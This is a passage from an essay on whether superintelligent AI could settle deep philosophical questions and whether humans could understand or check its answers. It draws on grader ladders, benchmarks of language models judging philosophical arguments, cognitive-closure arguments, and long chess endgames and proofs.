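However, reasoning may only make a thinker consistent. A machine that assumes only attitudes give life meaning can work out all the consequences, including that counting hairs is as meaningful as medicine, without contradicting itself. Another machine can start from objective value and be just as consistent. At least one of them is wrong, and more reasoning of the same kind may not reveal which. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a superintelligence might or might not be superhuman at philosophy.

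#### A ladder of graders

People can often recognize better work than they can produce. Most philosophers could not write like Derek Parfit, one of the leading moral philosophers of the past half-century, but they can tell that his work is very good. A ladder of graders would use this gap repeatedly:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade the answers of several AI models for the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
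2. Developers use those grades to train a model that is somewhat better at philosophy than most of its graders.
3. That model grades the next generation, which becomes better still.
4. The new generation grades its own successors, and so on for as long as each grader can recognize philosophy above its own level.

Developers could also build several ladders and compare the answers from the machines at the top. People could trust the answers on which the machines agreed and suspend judgment on the rest. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the ladders started from different graders and texts. The eight models that all affirmed life in the worldview survey had too much in common for their agreement to prove much.

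The ability to recognize better work may also fail as the work improves. Anyone at a piano competition can tell the finalists from a beginner, but ranking the finalists takes an expert, and experts often disagree. There may also be no single best view to reach. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal follower of Kant and the ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case better grading would never make them agree.

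Small errors can also add up. Suppose a ladder has ten rungs, each grader has a 95 percent chance of choosing a better successor, and one failure ruins everything above it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten rungs hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. For the whole ladder to be 95 percent reliable, each rung would need to be about 99.5 percent reliable.

The calculation is too pessimistic if later graders can repair earlier mistakes, or if the same weakness causes all the failures, because then the graders tend to succeed or fail together. But no grader would notice a weakness that they all share.

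#### Picking the best reasoner

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has proposed a way to avoid grading philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising of these plans. Developers would train several superintelligent machines, each with its own rules for forming beliefs. One machine might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to general principles. Some would favour simple theories, while others would accept complicated ones that fitted the data better.

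The developers would then test all the machines on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. They would put the philosophical questions to the machine that did best, or to a mixture of the best few in case one had an odd weakness. If a way of forming beliefs gets the right answer wherever people can check, they have a reason to trust its answers to questions they can't check.

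The plan depends on methods that work for one kind of question also working for the other, and they might not. A preference for simple theories has helped physicists, but it could mislead a machine about the meaning of life, because the simplest theory may be that life has no meaning. Anyone who starts with the wrong intuitions may also be unable to discover some philosophical truths, however well they reason. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a superintelligence would at least lack some common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of problems too big to picture.

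A second illustrative sum shows how much depends on the carrying over. Suppose the winning machine is right on 98 percent of checkable questions, and there is a 60 percent chance that its method works equally well in philosophy. (This 60 percent is made up for the example and has nothing to do with the estimate in the essay.) If the method doesn't carry over, suppose the machine can only guess among three answers, say that the meaning of life is subjective, objective or nonexistent. Its chance of being right is

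0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 1/3 ≈ 0.72,

or about 72 percent.

Making the machine perfect on checkable questions would raise this to only about 73 percent, while raising the chance of carrying over from 60 to 80 percent would bring it to 85. The developers can measure the 98 percent as precisely as they like, but no test on checkable questions directly measures the chance of carrying over, which matters more. They could get some indirect evidence by choosing a method for its results in mathematics alone and then testing it on forecasting. It is also generous to assume that a failed method does as well as a guess. If it always led to the same wrong answer, the original total would fall to 59 percent.

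### Machines that imitate philosophers

There are fewer tests of how well machines do philosophy than of how well they do mathematics, and some of them measure something other than philosophical ability. For example, *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) tested whether a population of machines would hold the same philosophical views as a population of people. It used an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science each rated 30 statements about science, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).

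For each of the 535 people, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera told GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to play a person with the same background and rate the same statements. A physicist's description included their field, years of experience and whether their work was more theoretical or experimental. A philosopher's description gave their stated position on whether science describes reality. The model came out before the survey, so it could not have memorized the results.

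The machines' mean rating of a statement differed on average by 8.4 points from the physicists' mean and by 8.9 from the philosophers'. The largest gap was 24.6 points, on a statement that general relativity is a useful tool and does not reveal an underlying order in nature. The machines leaned less than the humans towards scientific realism, roughly the view that science tells us what the world is really like. They were also more coherent, meaning their ratings of related statements fitted together better.

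These results measure how closely the machines' answers resemble people's. The averages matched, but the machines' ratings clustered around a middle value, while people often gave very high or very low ones. This clustering may account for some of the machines' extra coherence, because the measure gives higher scores to ratings that lie close together. Even a coherent set of views can be entirely wrong. If these machines had taken the PhilPapers survey and imitated its respondents well, they would have reproduced the disagreement about the meaning of life without helping to resolve it.

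Imitation may have more modest uses. In his 2024 essay *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl reports that language models mostly repeated commonplaces when he had them debate philosophy with each other. He thought they would be more useful for mapping what people had already argued. In a pilot study, he had models extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI, recording whether each author supported or opposed them. The resulting map placed supporters and opponents of the same theory near each other but on opposite sides. A similar map of the literature on life's meaning could show a superintelligence or a student which objections nobody had answered.

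Noichl was careful about predicting what machines would never do. While writing, he complained that models could not reliably answer which European countries begin with Q. A newer model, which he had asked only to look for typing errors, gave the correct answer, that no European country begins with Q.

### Machines that judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues measured something closer to philosophical skill. They tested whether models could tell a good objection from a bad one, because they could not score them on whether utilitarianism is true. They reasoned that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument, especially when they can see what it is a reply to.

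Their dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, each of which defends a position in ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics, AI safety or another field. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people produced 1,458 ratings, 946 of them by Emery Cooper. They scored each critique on how central its target was, how far it refuted that target, how much of it was correct, how clear it was, how much of it was padding and whether it stuck to one issue, then gave it an overall score from 0 to 1. Rating a short text and critique took them 5 to 15 minutes.

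An argument in one of the texts is meant to derive a moral conclusion from pure facts, which many philosophers consider impossible. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique in the dataset, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because someone can report what Aunt Dahlia believes without agreeing with her. A better critique is that the second premise introduces the moral claim, because anyone who says that all of her beliefs are true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the better one 0.95, 1 and 1.

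Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. It wrote several fluent paragraphs in support, calling the supposed error "a well-known fallacy". Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Showing a model some worked examples first made it reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

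Cooper and colleagues compared models on pairs of critiques of the same text. A model's loss on a pair was zero if it ranked the two critiques in the same order as Cooper, and the difference between her two scores if it reversed them. Reversing critiques she had scored 0.45 and 0.43 gave a loss of 0.02, while reversing a 1 and a 0 gave a loss of 1. They averaged these losses over 856 pairs.

GPT-5 did best, with an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings should get about half of the comparisons wrong, weighted by size, so GPT-5 got a little under a quarter wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had a loss of 0.158, which is hard to distinguish from random given the margins of error. It is one generation newer than the model whose prose had compared well with Dennett's, so a model can evidently write like a philosopher without being able to judge arguments like one.

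Within each company, newer and larger models generally judged arguments better. That is mild support for the idea that competence at philosophy comes with general ability. But many models can also reason at length before they answer, and here the extra reasoning made little difference:

| Model | Loss without extended reasoning | Loss with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
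| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

Lower numbers are better, and each has a margin of error of about 0.02, so none of these differences means much. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that what they learn there does not generalize to conceptual questions. If so, Shulman's plan may not work, because it needs good methods to carry over to those questions. But the evidence is mixed, because GPT-5 and o3-pro, the two best judges in the ranking, are reasoning models.

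The scores have some weaknesses. A model could score well by recognizing a critique's style, because the team's own long critiques are almost always strong and model-written ones are disproportionately weak. The raters could not see who had written a critique but could often guess. Many texts have only one critique or only bad ones, which leaves fewer useful comparisons.

### How far the human judges agreed

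All of this assumes that the human ratings are worth matching. To test that, Cooper and colleagues used a different measure, roughly the average distance between two judges' scores for the same critique, so these numbers can't be compared with the losses above. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.151 and 0.159. The best model of 2025 therefore agreed with Cooper less than the other experts did, but it was not very far behind.

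The experts agreed much more after talking. They first scored a set of 52 critiques independently, then discussed them in meetings for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a score only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Their final scores for the whole set differed from the group's average by 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5's scores. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed about how strong the critique was. This is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset, although the raters were a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues accept that others might have agreed less.

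Most of the large disagreements had come from reading a text or critique differently, and discussion usually cleared them up, but three remained. One concerned a critique of a text arguing that only active interference by others can make people unfree, so poverty does not. The critique's objection is that it would be odd to call a person whose government removed their legs at birth unfree to walk, but not a person born without legs. The four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 because they differed on how convincing the comparison felt.

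Graders may agree about whether an argument contradicts itself and still disagree about the cases that separate one theory of life's meaning from another. This is a problem because much of the debate compares such cases, for example doctors with spitters, or real lives with lives in an experience machine.

### Newer tests, and the limit of human grades

Cooper and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so their results do not show what current systems can do. A related newer paper, *ArgBench* (2026), combines 46 existing tasks on finding, judging and producing arguments, and reports results for five families of models. Larger models generally did better, but judging the quality of an argument was the hardest skill for all of them.

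In *ArgBench*, asking models to reason step by step was the best method for judging quality. Cooper and colleagues found that extended reasoning helped little, but their models wrote out some reasoning in every case, so they were measuring what still more reasoning would add. The two results may therefore be compatible.

Judges who work from the same statutes and precedents can reach different judgments because they disagree about what law is. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, therefore built one task to measure how well models understand such views and another to measure how well they apply them in legal reasoning. A machine could do both very well and still be unable to determine which view is correct, much as a good teacher can explain what Camus would say about a life without agreeing with him.

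Better scores on the rated arguments would also mean less as machines approached the raters' level. The test measures agreement with people, so a model would lose points for spotting a flaw that all the raters had missed. The ladder of graders would have the same problem at its first rung above human level. If the machine and its graders disagreed, either could be wrong, and the grades alone would not show which.

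The graders could still read the machine's reasons and see whether those reasons changed their minds. Cooper did something like this in 2025. Before the group discussed the 52 critiques, she reviewed most of her own ratings alongside the best models' judgments. Her scores moved considerably closer to the average the group later reached. But her impression was that nearly all of the benefit came from rechecking her own work rather than from seeing the models' judgments.

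## Whether some answers need concepts humans cannot have

Graders can judge a machine's reasons only if they understand the concepts in them. Usually they can learn a concept they lack, as someone who doesn't know what an isotope is can take a chemistry course. But some philosophers think that certain truths need concepts no human could learn. If the answer to a deep question were one of those truths, a superintelligence might know it and be unable to tell us.

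### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn named this predicament cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He defined a kind of mind as closed to a property or theory exactly when its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or understand that theory. The definition applies to kinds of mind, so a woman who never studied chemistry is not closed to isotopes, because other humans have learned about them. A monkey presumably is closed to isotopes, even though they are real.

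Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, make the conditions for cognitive closure more explicit. The obstacle must lie in the mind itself. Our inability to observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any creature in our position would have the same trouble. The obstacle must also hold in principle, which rules out a lack of time, money or interest. And it must be complete, so that the mind could never produce a true theory of the thing.

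McGinn shares a general argument for closure with the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. It goes roughly like this:

1. Other animals have fixed limits on the concepts they can form. Armadillos can't do arithmetic, and monkeys can't think about electrons.
2. Humans are animals too, and their brains evolved to help them survive and reproduce, not to understand everything.
3. So human minds probably have fixed limits of their own, and some true theories probably lie beyond them.
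4. Philosophers have worked on certain problems for centuries without settling them, which is what we would expect if the solutions lay beyond human limits.
5. So the solutions to some of those problems probably do lie beyond human limits.

The first three steps are fairly convincing, but they don't establish where the limits are. The limits might cover only matters that no human would ever ask about. The fourth step, which is supposed to connect the limits to philosophy, is weak. McGinn calls the long failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", since a solution might be found soon. Philosophers might also be stuck because the question is confused, or because someone has already found the right answer but can't convince the others.

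Another objection to comparing philosophers with monkeys is that philosophers can discuss the problems they may be unable to solve, while monkeys show no sign of wondering about electrons. McGinn replies that a mind can recognize a problem without being able to formulate the solution. He imagines a creature that can form concepts only by copying what it has perceived. It could watch ice melt and wonder why, but it could never think of the unobservable particles that explain it. Physics would permanently baffle this creature, even though melting has an ordinary physical explanation.

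McGinn's main argument is separate from the stalemate. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that people have only a few ways of looking for it. The first is to look inward. A man with toothache knows his pain directly, but however carefully he attends to it, he will not find out how it depends on his brain. The second is to look at the brain itself, where he would see shapes, colours and cells. McGinn doubts that his readers can imagine seeing anything there that would remove the mystery. The last is to infer something hidden from what is visible, as scientists inferred molecules by imagining very small versions of ordinary objects. But extending what we see in a brain only gives us more things of the same sort, and we need only physical properties to explain physical observations.

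McGinn thinks the mystery would disappear if God could give us the missing concept, but he does not think this is possible. A superintelligence trying to pass it on would presumably fail for the same reason. McGinn also says that our descendants could be stumped even with enormous frontal lobes, if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

The argument's claim about inference is doubtful. Physicists arrived at the "quantum states" of modern physics even though these are not small versions of anything visible. McGinn allows that parts of quantum theory may lie just within human limits. But if people have formed concepts so unlike what they can see, the example of molecules is not enough to show that they can never form the concepts needed to explain consciousness. McGinn later extended his view to free will, the self, knowledge and meaning (of words and thoughts,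 not of life). Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, argues that McGinn's three main arguments for this wider view are all inconclusive.

### Mysteries, and people who are always nine

Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which human minds could never solve because of the way they work. A question can be a problem for one species and a mystery for another. A rat can learn many mazes, but it will never learn one in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers, which a person could solve fairly easily.

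Chomsky thinks a mind can achieve things only because it has a definite structure, and that any such structure will suit some tasks and not others. In the same way, the genes that give a human embryo arms also prevent it from growing wings. He therefore doesn't regard limits on human understanding as a misfortune, since a mind without limits would have no abilities either.

A question humans cannot answer looks the same to them as one they have not answered yet, so they cannot tell from failure whether to keep trying. A superintelligence that understood human brains might be able to tell them, which would be useful even if it could say nothing else about the question. But people who stopped trying because of what it said would be taking its word for it.

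In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that what exists does not depend on what we can conceive. He asks us to imagine people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They can talk, and they know many true things, but they will never understand general relativity. It would be absurd to conclude that space is not curved in their world. Nagel then asks us to imagine beings who stand to us as we stand to these people. We can't say what those beings would know, but we can understand the idea that there are facts beyond our concepts.

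Nagel's example of a nine-year-old who can't understand relativity makes this idea hard to dismiss as nonsense. It is less clear that the example shows a difference in kinds of concept, since the child may fail simply because relativity has too many steps to hold in mind at once. A person who couldn't follow a superintelligence for that reason would need a better memory, or perhaps just a way to write the steps down.

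### Giving advice to ants

No human can give an example of an option that humans cannot conceive, because describing it would require conceiving it. Conitzer uses an analogy instead. He writes a series of fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it.

In one memoir, the humans come to feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them right next to the ant colonies and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants would think this worse than having no humans around, but they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

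Another memoir describes humans who may study whatever they like but serve the ants only as an oracle. The humans eventually learn to tell the ants where to find food and where predators are. Although they are honest, willing and extremely well informed, they cannot explain infectious disease, because the ants lack the concepts that the explanation needs. The ants are therefore helpless when a fungus arrives.

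A later memoir describes a council that tries to work out what ants *would* want if they understood what humans understand. On its advice, engineers send some ants away at nearly the speed of light so those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question makes sense, because ants that could understand these possibilities would be very different from actual ants.

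The memoirs show how a mind might have valuable knowledge that it could not pass on to a simpler one. They don't show that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above ants, which Conitzer assumes for the sake of argument. He considers that this may be false, because language and culture, perhaps with help from AI, might allow people to keep learning until nothing important remained out of reach. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human brains are already close to the highest possible intelligence, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. As some evidence against it, he points out that people seem to have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of quantum physics in the century since it was developed.

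The analogy also leaves out that humans, unlike ants, can talk about things they do not yet understand, which is how most teaching begins. A person can ask what a disease is, hear that it is a bit like an invisible predator, and then ask how the two differ. People might still be unable to learn what a superintelligence knows, but they could at least ask it questions.

### Quantum mechanics and the feeling of understanding

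Quantum mechanics is a good test of these claims because it is very successful but very hard to make sense of. According to the theory, a particle can be in a superposition, which physicists often describe as being in two places at once. Hardly anyone can picture this, but physicists can write down the equations and predict very accurately what such particles will do.

Vlerick and Boudry use this example to distinguish two kinds of closure. Representational closure means we can never produce a true theory of something. Psychological closure means we can never intuitively grasp a true theory, even if we have one. We may be psychologically closed to superposition, but if quantum mechanics is broadly correct, we are not representationally closed to it.

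People can also fully grasp a false theory. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, was easy to believe because it was easy to grasp. Vlerick and Boudry therefore think it is a mistake to treat the feeling of understanding as evidence for or against a theory. When McGinn describes how the head spins at the thought of a brain producing consciousness, they reply that this could only be evidence of psychological closure, since the true theory of consciousness might make everyone's head spin too.

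That is a good answer to anyone who concludes that a problem is beyond us because it baffles us. It works less well against McGinn's argument about perception and introspection, which concludes that we could not form the necessary concept. Vlerick and Boudry accept that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that asking what a single brain can do by itself is misleading. People cannot see ultraviolet light unaided, but instruments turn it into something visible. Scientists cannot work out the behaviour of the earth's climate in their heads, but they can build a mathematical model and let computers do the calculations. Confirming that the Higgs boson exists took thousands of people and a vast machine. Probably no individual understands every detail of how physicists discovered the particle, but Boudry and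 colleagues think that the scientific community understands it collectively.

Metaphors also extend the mind. Physicists once explained the atom as a small solar system, with electrons going round a nucleus like planets round the sun. Students still learn this picture before they learn where it fails and replace it with a better one. The solar system was itself once hard to understand, and Newton explained it by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. One metaphor can become the starting point for another. After years of practice, experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before they have worked out why.

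Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and report that humans will never understand curved space or quantum mechanics. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but the report was wrong. If human understanding has a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to take more and more effort without ever becoming impossible.

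This history is encouraging, but it is a record of successes. It includes curved space because people eventually formed the concept. If humans could never form some concept, historians could not list it as a failure, because nobody would know what had been missed. Boudry and colleagues are right that nobody can rule out every possible combination of tools, but nobody can show that some combination will work for every question either.

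The physicists' position at least suggests how people might deal with a strange answer from a machine. People can understand an answer well enough to use it without having a mental picture of it. A student who can use quantum mechanics to design a laser understands a good deal of the theory, whether or not she can picture what it describes.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, which means that they can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand.

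Part of Deutsch's argument comes from the theory of computation. Ordinary computers are universal, meaning that each could run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that such a computer could simulate any physical process, including whatever goes on inside a superintelligence. A person can carry out any step that a computer can, using pencil and paper if necessary. A superintelligence could have more speed and memory than we do, but we can add to our own with machines. Boudry and colleagues similarly suggest that other animals may be like adding machines and humans more like universal computers. If this is right, the only answers we couldn't follow would be those with reasons too long to work through.

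Quantum mechanics fits Deutsch's view fairly well. He helped found the field of quantum computing, and he thinks quantum mechanics makes perfect sense as a description of many parallel universes. Many physicists disagree with him about the universes, but they seem to understand his claim.

The weak point is the step from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A woman who knows no Hungarian could work through a translation program's calculations by hand and produce excellent Hungarian sentences without knowing what they mean. She could likewise carry out every step of a superintelligence's reasoning without understanding it. Deutsch would say that understanding comes from inventing and criticizing explanations, and that this ability is universal too. Perhaps it is, but the mathematics of computers doesn't prove it. Mathematicians can define a universal computer exactly and prove that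 a particular design is one, but nobody has a comparable definition of a universal explainer, let alone a proof that humans meet it.

### Languages nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that there could not be a language full of truths we could never translate, which would rule out a superintelligence having one.

Suppose explorers meet creatures who make complicated noises. To find out whether the noises are a language, the explorers have to work out what some of them mean. They can do this only by assuming that the creatures mostly believe sensible things about their surroundings, such as that it is raining when it is. If the explorers can't translate any of the noises, they have no reason to think the creatures are saying anything. If they can translate most of them, they and the creatures must already share many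 beliefs and concepts. Davidson thought that a partial failure of translation would not reveal an alien set of concepts either, because the explorers could never clearly tell a strange concept from a strange belief about something familiar.

A physicist from 1850 could not follow much of a modern lecture on superposition. But she would recognize the arithmetic, the magnets and many of the instruments, and she could learn the rest from there. In this case, Davidson seems right that shared ground makes the unfamiliar part learnable.

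A superintelligence that spoke fluent English would have much in common with us, and nobody would doubt that it had a language. But it might have a few thoughts that it could never convey to us. Nagel uses his nine-year-olds to reply to Davidson on this point. One of them could argue in the same way that no language could express truths that his own could not, and he would be wrong.

We might also have evidence that a message means something even if we can't translate it. If two machines exchanged messages that no human could interpret, and regularly produced a working vaccine afterwards, it would be reasonable to think the messages meant something. Davidson's argument gives us a reason to be suspicious when someone claims to have a profound message that nobody can translate, but it doesn't show that humans can understand every truth.

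### Facts that no human language could state

Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether there are any facts that humans can neither state nor think. He calls a fact ineffable only if people could not represent it even with unlimited time and memory. This excludes facts that people can think but never know, such as whether the number of grains of sand on earth on 18 February 1923 was odd or even. It also excludes facts that would take longer than a lifetime to state, such as the distance between every pair of those grains.

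He proposes a test that applies directly to superintelligence. He imagines an alien that can represent every fact and has also mastered our language. If we are missing only an object, the alien can tell us its name, and we can then talk about it much as we talk about Socrates without having met him. But if the alien could not communicate a fact to us however hard it tried, that fact would be ineffable.

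Hofweber thinks the most likely cause would be a structure missing from human thought. "The bridge is old" attaches a property to an object, while "The bridge fell because the bolts rusted" connects one fact to another with "because". If human thought needs several structures to describe the world, there may be others it lacks. Learning a new name from the alien would not give us a missing structure.

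He gives several reasons to expect ineffable facts. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and there could be creatures who can represent facts that are similarly beyond us. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the facts that exist were exactly those that human brains can represent. Finally, he argues that there seem to be more facts than sentences. We have finitely many words and every sentence comes to an end, so all possible sentences could in principle fit in a single numbered list. The real numbers (all the points on a continuous line) cannot fit in such a list, and for each of them there is the fact that it is a real number.

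The argument about numbers may prove less than it seems. By Hofweber's own test, an alien that could pick out one of the unnamed numbers could give us a name for it. We could never have names for all of them at once, but that doesn't mean there is any particular one we couldn't name. The bee and the coincidence are better reasons to take ineffable facts seriously.

Hofweber uses whole numbers to explain how there could be facts that human concepts can't describe, even though scientists never run into them. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, so a creature that knew only those operations would never come across a half. It might naturally conclude that whole numbers were the only numbers, although there are infinitely many others between any two of them.

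Human concepts might form a similarly closed system. If we can represent an event, we can usually represent its cause, and if we can represent a fact, we can usually represent its explanation. Ineffable facts would then make no difference to someone asking who ate an apple or why the sky is blue, but we could still be wrong about reality as a whole because of them, such as whether everything is made of matter. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, Hofweber concludes that this supports humility in metaphysics, the study of the most general features of reality, but not in ordinary inquiry.

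McGinn thinks that we can ask how the brain produces consciousness but lack the concepts to explain it. On Hofweber's hypothesis, by contrast, people who can state a question of that kind can generally state its answer too, even if they never find out that it is correct. Both could be right if consciousness were an exception.

Hofweber then questions the assumption, held by most philosophers, that facts exist independently of us and that "every fact" refers to all of them. Words such as "something" do not always refer to things that exist. If a girl wants a unicorn, she wants something, even though there are no unicorns. Perhaps "every fact can be stated" merely sums up sentences of our own language, and means that we can state that snow is white, that grass is green, and so on. On that reading, the claim is true, because we can state each of those.

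Hofweber admits that this may look like a "cheap trick". A bee that could sum up its own signals in the same way would also conclude that it could represent everything, even though it would have missed facts about the Greek economy. Hofweber still favours this account of how we talk about facts, and in another essay he argues that human minds are in a sense central to reality. If he is right, there are no ineffable facts for a superintelligence to discover, though there could still be facts that people cannot understand.

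### Now, ever, and after enhancement

"Humans cannot grasp it" might mean that nobody can grasp it now, that no unaided human ever could, or that no human ever could even with an extended or enhanced mind. Extending a mind means adding something outside the brain, such as a notebook, a computer or a team of colleagues. Enhancing it means changing the brain itself.

The long stalemates in philosophy are weak evidence that nobody can grasp certain answers now, and they are not evidence that nobody ever could. Forty thousand years ago nobody could grasp curved space, but people have since learned to. Answers that are out of reach only for now call for patience and good teaching.

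Comparisons with ants, bees and nine-year-olds suggest that some things would be permanently beyond an unaided human brain. This is easy to accept, because a detailed climate model already is, and nobody concludes from this that the climate is incomprehensible. People consulting a superintelligence need to know whether they could understand its answer with aids such as libraries and computers. The comparisons with animals provide little evidence about this, because ants and bees have never had such aids.

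McGinn's argument about consciousness, if it works, would apply even if we had computers or larger brains to help us, because neither would change where our concepts come from. But it doesn't cover every enhancement. McGinn thinks a mind might escape this limit if it formed *all* its concepts the way we seem to form mathematical ones, without relying on perception or introspection. He suggests this may be how to think of God's mind. No teacher could make up for the missing structures Hofweber describes, but his question is about creatures like us, so it leaves open what a redesigned brain could do. Conitzer sets aside cyborgs and altered brains from the start.

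Only Fodor's version covers every enhanced human. He argues that any finite mind has some built-in structure that will always exclude certain thoughts, so even the most enhanced person would have limits. But the excluded thoughts could differ from person to person, so there may be no single thought that every enhanced person would be unable to think.

If a superintelligence understands an answer, at least one kind of mind can understand it. In McGinn's terms, humans would be only relatively closed to it, and the question would be how much a person would have to change to understand it. Deutsch would expect more time, memory and good explanations to be enough. If he is wrong, the change might have to be drastic. An ant would need something like a human brain to understand an anteater farm, and with that brain it might no longer care about the colony it had been trying to save.

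## Answers whose reasons are too long to follow

Even if people are universal explainers, as Deutsch claims, the reasons for some answers could be too long for them to work through. A person might understand every concept and every step but never reach the end, or reach it without seeing why the conclusion is true. Chess and mathematics already provide examples.

### Perfect play in chess

An endgame tablebase is a computer file that lists every possible position with a small number of chess pieces and records the result of each with perfect play. Programmers build it by working backwards from checkmate, in steps that are each simple enough for a beginner to carry out. They start with a list of every position in which Black is in checkmate, then add those from which White can reach a listed position in a single move. Next they add the positions in which every move Black has leads to one already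 on the list. They repeat the last two steps until they find no new positions. Then they do the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws.

The endgame of king, rook and knight against king and two knights has 17,823,400,766 positions with White to move. According to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002), White needs 262 moves to force mate in exactly one of them, apart from its mirror images. The only winning first move is a quiet king move. Eleven of White's first fourteen moves are the only winning moves in their positions, and so are all ten from move 125 to move 134. If the black king starts one square to the left, White wins in 121 moves, and if it starts one square further up, the game is a draw.

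White often seems to make no progress for dozens of moves, or restricts the black knights and then lets them go again. ChessBase thinks it quite likely that nobody will ever understand the point of the moves, though a few decades of intense work might help. The Dutch novelist Tim Krabbé, a strong player himself, wrote that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. He compared playing through them to "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian." People can learn Estonian or have it translated, but translation wouldn't help with these moves, because every chess player can already read them.

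In 2012 a seven-piece tablebase turned up a forced mate in 549 moves. Krabbé looked at the positions after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves, and all five seemed to him equally far from a win. Putting them in order is a good test of understanding, because someone who saw White's plan could do it. The longest eight-piece win in ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) takes 584 moves, counting only the moves until a capture, a promotion or mate. Counted the same way, the 262-move win takes 243 moves, the record Stiller reported in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*.

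A long win can still be understandable. Two knights can need 115 moves to beat a pawn, yet the Russian analyst Alexei Troitsky worked out much of that endgame by hand, and tablebases later confirmed much of what he found. In his method, one knight blocks the pawn while the other pieces drive the enemy king towards a corner, and then the blocking knight joins them to give mate. A player can remember these stages without memorizing 115 moves. Nobody seems to have found comparable stages in the 262-move win.

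People can still have good reason to trust a tablebase, because they understand how programmers build one, and a separate program can check that each entry agrees with the entries for positions one move away. This lets them believe that a move wins, but the only explanation they have of why it wins is the list of every reply Black could make and White's answer to each.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

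The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². For example, 3, 4 and 5 can't all be the same colour, because 9 + 16 = 25. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

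A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To prove that no colouring works for 7,825, the program had to rule out every possibility. It split the problem into a million cases and, using 800 processor cores, eliminated them all in about two days. A typical step in the reasoning is no harder than noticing that if 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. But the full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Suppose someone reads 1,500 bytes a minute, which is about 250 English words, and never stops to eat or sleep. Reading the proof would take

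200,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 133,000,000,000 minutes,

or about 250,000 years.

Boudry and colleagues argue that a community can understand something that none of its members fully understands, so perhaps people could divide the proof among themselves. A million readers could take one case each and, at the same pace, finish in about three months. Each would learn that no colouring works once a few dozen numbers have particular colours. Together they would have verified the theorem, but it is hard to see how a million such reports would add up to an understanding of why it is true.

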